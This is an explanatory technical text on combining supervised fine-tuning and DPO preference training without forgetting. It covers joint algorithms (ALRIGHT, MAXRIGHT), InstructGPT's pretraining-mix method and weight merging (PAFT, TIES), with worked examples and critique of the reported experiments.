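SFT demonstrations and preference pairs often serve different aims. A company might have demonstrations that teach a chat model to handle its customers' questions, and preference pairs on unrelated prompts that make answers polite and safe. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses doesn't help here, because the demonstrations the model should imitate are in the other dataset. If the developer trains on one dataset and then the other, the second stage can undo part of what the model learned in the first.

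### Two losses as a trade-off

Fernando and colleagues treat the problem as a choice between two losses, each on its own dataset, and combine them in a weighted sum:

$$f_\mu(\theta) = \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

The weight $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the importance of the preference pairs. (They write it as λ, which in earlier sections was the weight of the SFT term.)

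A model is Pareto optimal if no other model has a lower value of one loss without a higher value of the other. The Pareto optimal models form the Pareto front. Suppose model P has a DPO loss of 0.5 and an SFT loss of 1.2, model Q has 0.4 and 1.4, and model R has 0.6 and 1.5. P and Q can both be on the front, but R can't, because P has lower values of both losses. Minimising $f_\mu$ gives a model on the front, and changing $\mu$ changes which one. Sequential training can fail by ending at a model like R, or by ending on the front but far from the trade-off the developer wanted.

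An illustration with two parameters, one preference pair and one demonstration shows the first kind of failure. In the plotted run, DPO moves the parameters to a point where the DPO loss is low. SFT then moves them to a point where the SFT loss is low but the DPO loss is high again, missing a region where both are low. Alternating between the losses leads into that region. However, with the feature values the paper lists, a gradient step on either loss also lowers the other. The forgetting in the plot must therefore come from something else, such as the weight decay in these runs, or from feature values that differ from the printed ones.

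### The gap that sequential training can leave

The theory uses a simplified model. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi_{y,x}$, and its probability is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top \phi_{y,x})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\theta^\top \phi_{y',x})}$$

This corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. Both losses are then convex in $\theta$, so any local minimum is also a global one.

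According to the theorem, sequential training on some datasets leaves a gap that longer training does not remove. If both stages have the same number of steps and are long enough, the final model's $f_\mu$ stays above the best possible value by at least a fixed amount, for every $\mu$ strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof uses a single parameter $\theta$, one pair and one demonstration, with the losses

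$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\theta/2+5}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

The DPO loss falls as $\theta$ decreases, and the SFT loss falls as $\theta$ increases. With equal weights, the average of the two is lowest at $\theta = -5$, where both losses are 2.58. A long DPO stage takes $\theta$ far below that value, and an equally long SFT stage then brings it back up past zero. At zero, the DPO loss is 5.01 and the SFT loss is 0.69, so the average is 2.85, and it rises as $\theta$ increases further.

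This example shows less than the theorem may suggest. One loss always rises when the other falls, so every value of $\theta$ is on the Pareto front. Sequential training ends at the wrong trade-off here, but no other model would be better on both losses. The SFT stage also passes through the best compromise, $\theta = -5$. With 10,000 steps per stage and a learning rate of 0.1 in the proof's update rule, DPO takes $\theta$ from 0 to about −22. SFT then reaches −5 after about 175 steps and ends at about 12. Stopping SFT at step 175 would close the gap, and so would running all 10,000 SFT steps with a learning rate 57 times lower.

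### Two joint algorithms

Minimising the weighted sum directly takes a lot of computing resources, so Fernando and colleagues propose two algorithms that update on only one of the losses at each step.

The first, ALRIGHT, is the weighted coin flip from the first section, which picks a preference batch with probability $\mu$ and a demonstration batch otherwise. In the convex setting, the expected gap to the best value of $f_\mu$ shrinks at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Going from 10,000 steps to a million reduces this bound by a factor of only about 7.

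The second algorithm, MAXRIGHT, chooses which loss to update on by comparing how far each is above its minimum. The developer first estimates the two minimums by training the model on each dataset separately. At each step of the joint run, the algorithm multiplies the DPO loss's gap above its minimum by $\mu$ and the SFT loss's gap by $1-\mu$, then updates on the loss with the larger result. Suppose the DPO loss is 0.60 with a minimum of 0.40, the SFT loss is 1.5 with a minimum of 1.2, and $\mu$ is 0.5. The weighted gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, so the next step uses a demonstration batch.

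Computing both losses at every step would lose much of the saving, so MAXRIGHT computes both only every tenth step. In between, it updates only the gap for the loss it is training, and switches to the other loss when that gap becomes the smaller of the two. Computing both losses only every thousandth step made training swing back and forth between the two aims.

The weight has a different meaning in the two algorithms. ALRIGHT minimises a weighted sum, whereas MAXRIGHT is designed to equalise the weighted gaps. With $\mu$ at 0.75, MAXRIGHT's target is a DPO gap one third the size of the SFT gap. The paper proves convergence only for ALRIGHT.

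### What the experiments compared

Fernando and colleagues trained Pythia 1B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on a public set of human preferences between chat responses and on Alpaca-GPT4, which contains instructions with answers written by GPT-4. When Pythia was trained with DPO and then SFT, the final model favoured the SFT loss over the DPO loss, even though it had made five passes over the preference pairs and only one over the demonstrations.

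The Llama runs used 24,000 demonstrations and 6,000 preference pairs. The sequential runs did SFT first and divided four passes between the stages, and the joint runs used the matching value of $\mu$. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, then the percentage of answers that GPT-4-Turbo preferred to the chosen responses in the preference dataset's test set.

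| Method | 75% SFT | Equal shares | 75% DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 / 57.2 | 72.8 / 65.6 | 72.7 / 59.4 |
| Weighted sum | 73.5 / 81.9 | 73.4 / 84.2 | 72.3 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 88.3 | 72.7 / 85.8 | 75.5 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 86.6 | 73.4 / 86.1 | 74.2 / 83.8 |

The joint methods beat sequential training on win rate by 19 to 31 points. Their advantage on MMLU is small, and three of the nine joint runs scored below the matching sequential run. ALRIGHT's MMLU score falls and then rises as the share of DPO grows, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of that share.

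The win rates probably measure how much the model retained from the demonstrations, because GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and a judge from the GPT-4 family compared the answers. When asked what goes in a tackle box, a sequentially trained model answered, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The jointly trained models gave fuller answers in the style of the demonstrations. But in the Pythia runs that did SFT first, sequential training got closer to the lowest DPO loss than the joint methods did. The evidence therefore suggests that the DPO stage erased much of the SFT stage, but not that joint training learns preferences better. The comparison lacks a model trained only on the demonstrations, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

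The difference in training time is clearer. The weighted sum took more than 50% longer than sequential training on Pythia and up to 58% longer on Llama. The two new algorithms took about as long as sequential training, apart from the separate runs used to estimate the lowest losses for MAXRIGHT. Those estimates can be reused for other values of $\mu$.

### Whether a better second stage would close the gap

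The sequential runs in the comparison did not use the remedies that work in the one-parameter example. All methods used the same learning rate. The joint methods had a stopping rule based on an estimated Pareto front, but the sequential runs had none. The shortest second stage was a full pass over the data, or a quarter of the Llama training. In the example, the best stopping point comes less than 2% of the way through the second stage.

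With more parameters, stopping early may not be a perfect fix, because the second stage can miss the best compromise between the two losses. Suppose the first stage minimises the loss $5x^2 + \tfrac12 y^2$, and the second follows the gradient of $\tfrac12(x-1)^2 + 5(y-1)^2$. The sum of the two losses is 5.5 if the second stage runs to the end and 0.96 at the best stopping point, compared with 0.91 for joint training. Stopping early removes nearly all of the avoidable loss in this invented example. The remaining gap could be larger in a language model, and a developer would have to track both losses during the second stage to find a good stopping point.

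Replay, or mixing some of the first stage's data into the second stage, should close the gap entirely in the convex setting. ALRIGHT's guarantee holds from any starting point, including a model that has already finished a first stage. A second stage that picks first-stage batches with the right probability is the same as running ALRIGHT from that model, so it approaches the same optimum. Replay requires the old data, which someone fine-tuning a released chat model usually lacks. The experiments did not include replay either.

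The convex analysis also holds the hidden embeddings fixed, whereas real training changes them. The experiments with single-token answers showed that these changes can shift probability to unintended responses, which could make forgetting worse. But a network with billions of parameters may be able to fit two datasets that conflict in the proof, where there is only one parameter. The theorem establishes only that some datasets conflict. Fernando and colleagues looked for conflicts in their own data by matching similar prompts across the two datasets. Some matched prompts had very different responses, but the prompts mostly shared sentence structure rather than meaning, and the researchers do not regard the result as conclusive.

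Without convexity, joint training is not guaranteed to reach the optimum either. Some points on the Pareto front may not minimise the weighted sum for any $\mu$. Minimising the largest weighted gap, as MAXRIGHT tries to do, can in principle reach such points, but training may still get stuck before then.

### Pretraining text during reinforcement learning

Mixing old data into preference training is older than DPO. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model based on GPT-3. They ran SFT and then reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that raises the reward in small, limited steps. PPO made the model worse than GPT-3 at several standard language tasks, a loss known as an alignment tax. To reduce it, they added a term that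 keeps ordinary pretraining text likely:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\gamma$, the weight of the added term, is 27.8. The method, PPO-ptx, used eight pretraining passages for every response the model generated and doubled the training time. The added term has the same form as an SFT loss, but it is meant to preserve old abilities rather than teach new ones.

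The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of a text, and SQuADv2 and DROP test whether it can answer questions about a passage. The TruthfulQA row gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative. Only the TruthfulQA prompts contained worked examples (six questions with answers).

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
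|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

The pretraining text recovered about 16 of the 21 points that PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and 10 of the 15 lost on translation, but only 2 of the 14 lost on DROP. The SFT baseline had a similarly low DROP score, so reinforcement learning may not have caused most of that loss. With worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within 2 points of it on DROP. On TruthfulQA, PPO-ptx lost about 6 points of PPO's large improvement. Human raters liked the two versions about equally, though they slightly preferred plain PPO among the larger models.

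Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining text. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value and calculated it relative to the original GPT-3 model. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP still dropped, and the reward fell sharply. The performance drops probably remained because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts, so it does little to directly constrain how the model handles other kinds of text. Fernando and colleagues make the same argument about DPO's pull toward the reference model, which acts only on the preference data.

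Mixing in pretraining text slows forgetting but does not stop it. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for twice as long with this text mixed in, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

### Demonstrations and rewards in one stage

Recent work on reasoning mixes demonstrations with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. In a preliminary experiment, *SRFT* (2025) compares three approaches: reinforcement learning alone, SFT for varying numbers of steps followed by reinforcement learning, and a single stage that adds the two losses with equal weight. The single stage trained more efficiently than the sequential runs. When 350 steps of SFT came before 150 of reinforcement learning, performance dropped temporarily after the switch. *SRFT* attributes this drop partly to the demonstrations, which came from other models and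 were not always the best solutions to learn from, so the SFT stage may have moved the policy in a poor direction.

A result like this doesn't directly apply to DPO on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new responses, so bad ones that gain probability soon get low rewards and become less likely again. DPO on fixed pairs doesn't have this correction, so an SFT loss may have to prevent damage that new responses would correct in reinforcement learning.

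In reinforcement learning, demonstrations also supply solutions that the model would rarely find by itself. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, eight samples will include a correct solution less than 1% of the time. When all eight fail, the reward carries no information about how to solve the problem. A demonstration provides a solution immediately. In offline preference training, the chosen response already provides one.

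Any claim that mixing works better depends on how well the researchers tuned the sequential baseline. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes a stricter design than the one Fernando and colleagues used. In this design, researchers train six starting models on a corpus of reasoning text, for one, two or four passes at each of two learning rates. They then run reinforcement learning from all six and use the run with the highest final accuracy as the sequential baseline. The mixed run uses the same reinforcement learning settings and adds examples from the reasoning corpus to every batch. Because they select the baseline after both stages, mixing is less likely to win only because the first stage was too long or its learning rate too high.

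### Training apart and merging the weights

Another way to prevent one stage from undoing the other is to keep them entirely separate. In *PAFT*, Pentyala, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of the same pretrained model, one with SFT on UltraChat and the other with DPO on UltraFeedback. Both runs used LoRA, so each produced a set of changes to the original weights. The researchers then combined the two sets and added the result to the original model.

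Task arithmetic, the simplest way to combine the runs, adds their parameter changes with chosen weights. Opposing changes to the same parameter can cancel, even if one matters far more. TIES tries to prevent this. It keeps only the largest changes from each run, determines for each parameter whether the positive or negative changes are larger in total, and averages the changes with that sign. If SFT changes a parameter by +0.03 and DPO changes it by −0.01, a plain average gives +0.01, while TIES gives +0.03.

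Most of the DPO changes were close to zero, unlike most of the SFT changes. To make the SFT changes sparse too, Pentyala and colleagues penalised the sum of the changes' absolute values, which brought more than 90% of them close to zero. The table gives average scores on six tests: ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and Winogrande, a test of common sense.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B |
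|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.5 | 58.8 |
| Sparse SFT, then DPO | 63.9 | 58.9 |
| SFT and DPO, task arithmetic | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| SFT and DPO, TIES | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| Sparse SFT and DPO, task arithmetic | 64.9 | 66.3 |
| Sparse SFT and DPO, TIES | 65.2 | 66.0 |

The best merged Mistral model scored 1.8 points above ordinary sequential training and 1.9 above DPO alone. Most of its advantage over sequential training came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The Llama gain over sequential training was much larger, at 7.5 points, but that baseline is suspiciously weak. Running DPO after SFT lowered the Llama model's score by 3.7 points compared with SFT alone, although it improved Mistral. All the runs used settings from the Zephyr recipe for Mistral, which may not suit Llama.

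How much sparsity helped depended on the merging method. Sparsity added 6.3 points for Mistral and 4.9 for Llama with TIES, which had done badly with ordinary SFT, but less than half a point with task arithmetic. With plain linear averaging, the sparse version was slightly worse for both models, contrary to the paper's claim that sparsity helped with every method. Pentyala and colleagues tried five merging methods and judged them on the same six tests, so the best scores are slightly inflated.

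Part of the benefit may come from changing the model less. Averaging two sets of changes halves each of them, and smaller changes cause less forgetting. Shrinking the changes from sequential training by the same factor would test this, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline. In the one-parameter example, averaging the separately trained DPO and SFT models gives a value very close to −5, the best compromise, because the two losses mirror each other around −5. There is no reason to expect the same of real losses.

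Five of the six tests are multiple-choice, so they show little about how well the merged models write. This matters because the DPO half starts from a base model, and in the budget study preference training often did little to teach such a model to write good answers. Merged models also did well on AlpacaEval, but those models started from ones that other developers had already fine-tuned, and there was no sequential run for comparison.

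A merged model is also harder to repair. If it fails on some kind of request after release, further SFT can cause the forgetting that merging was meant to avoid. The developer can instead train a new set of changes and merge them in, but each set can interfere with earlier ones.
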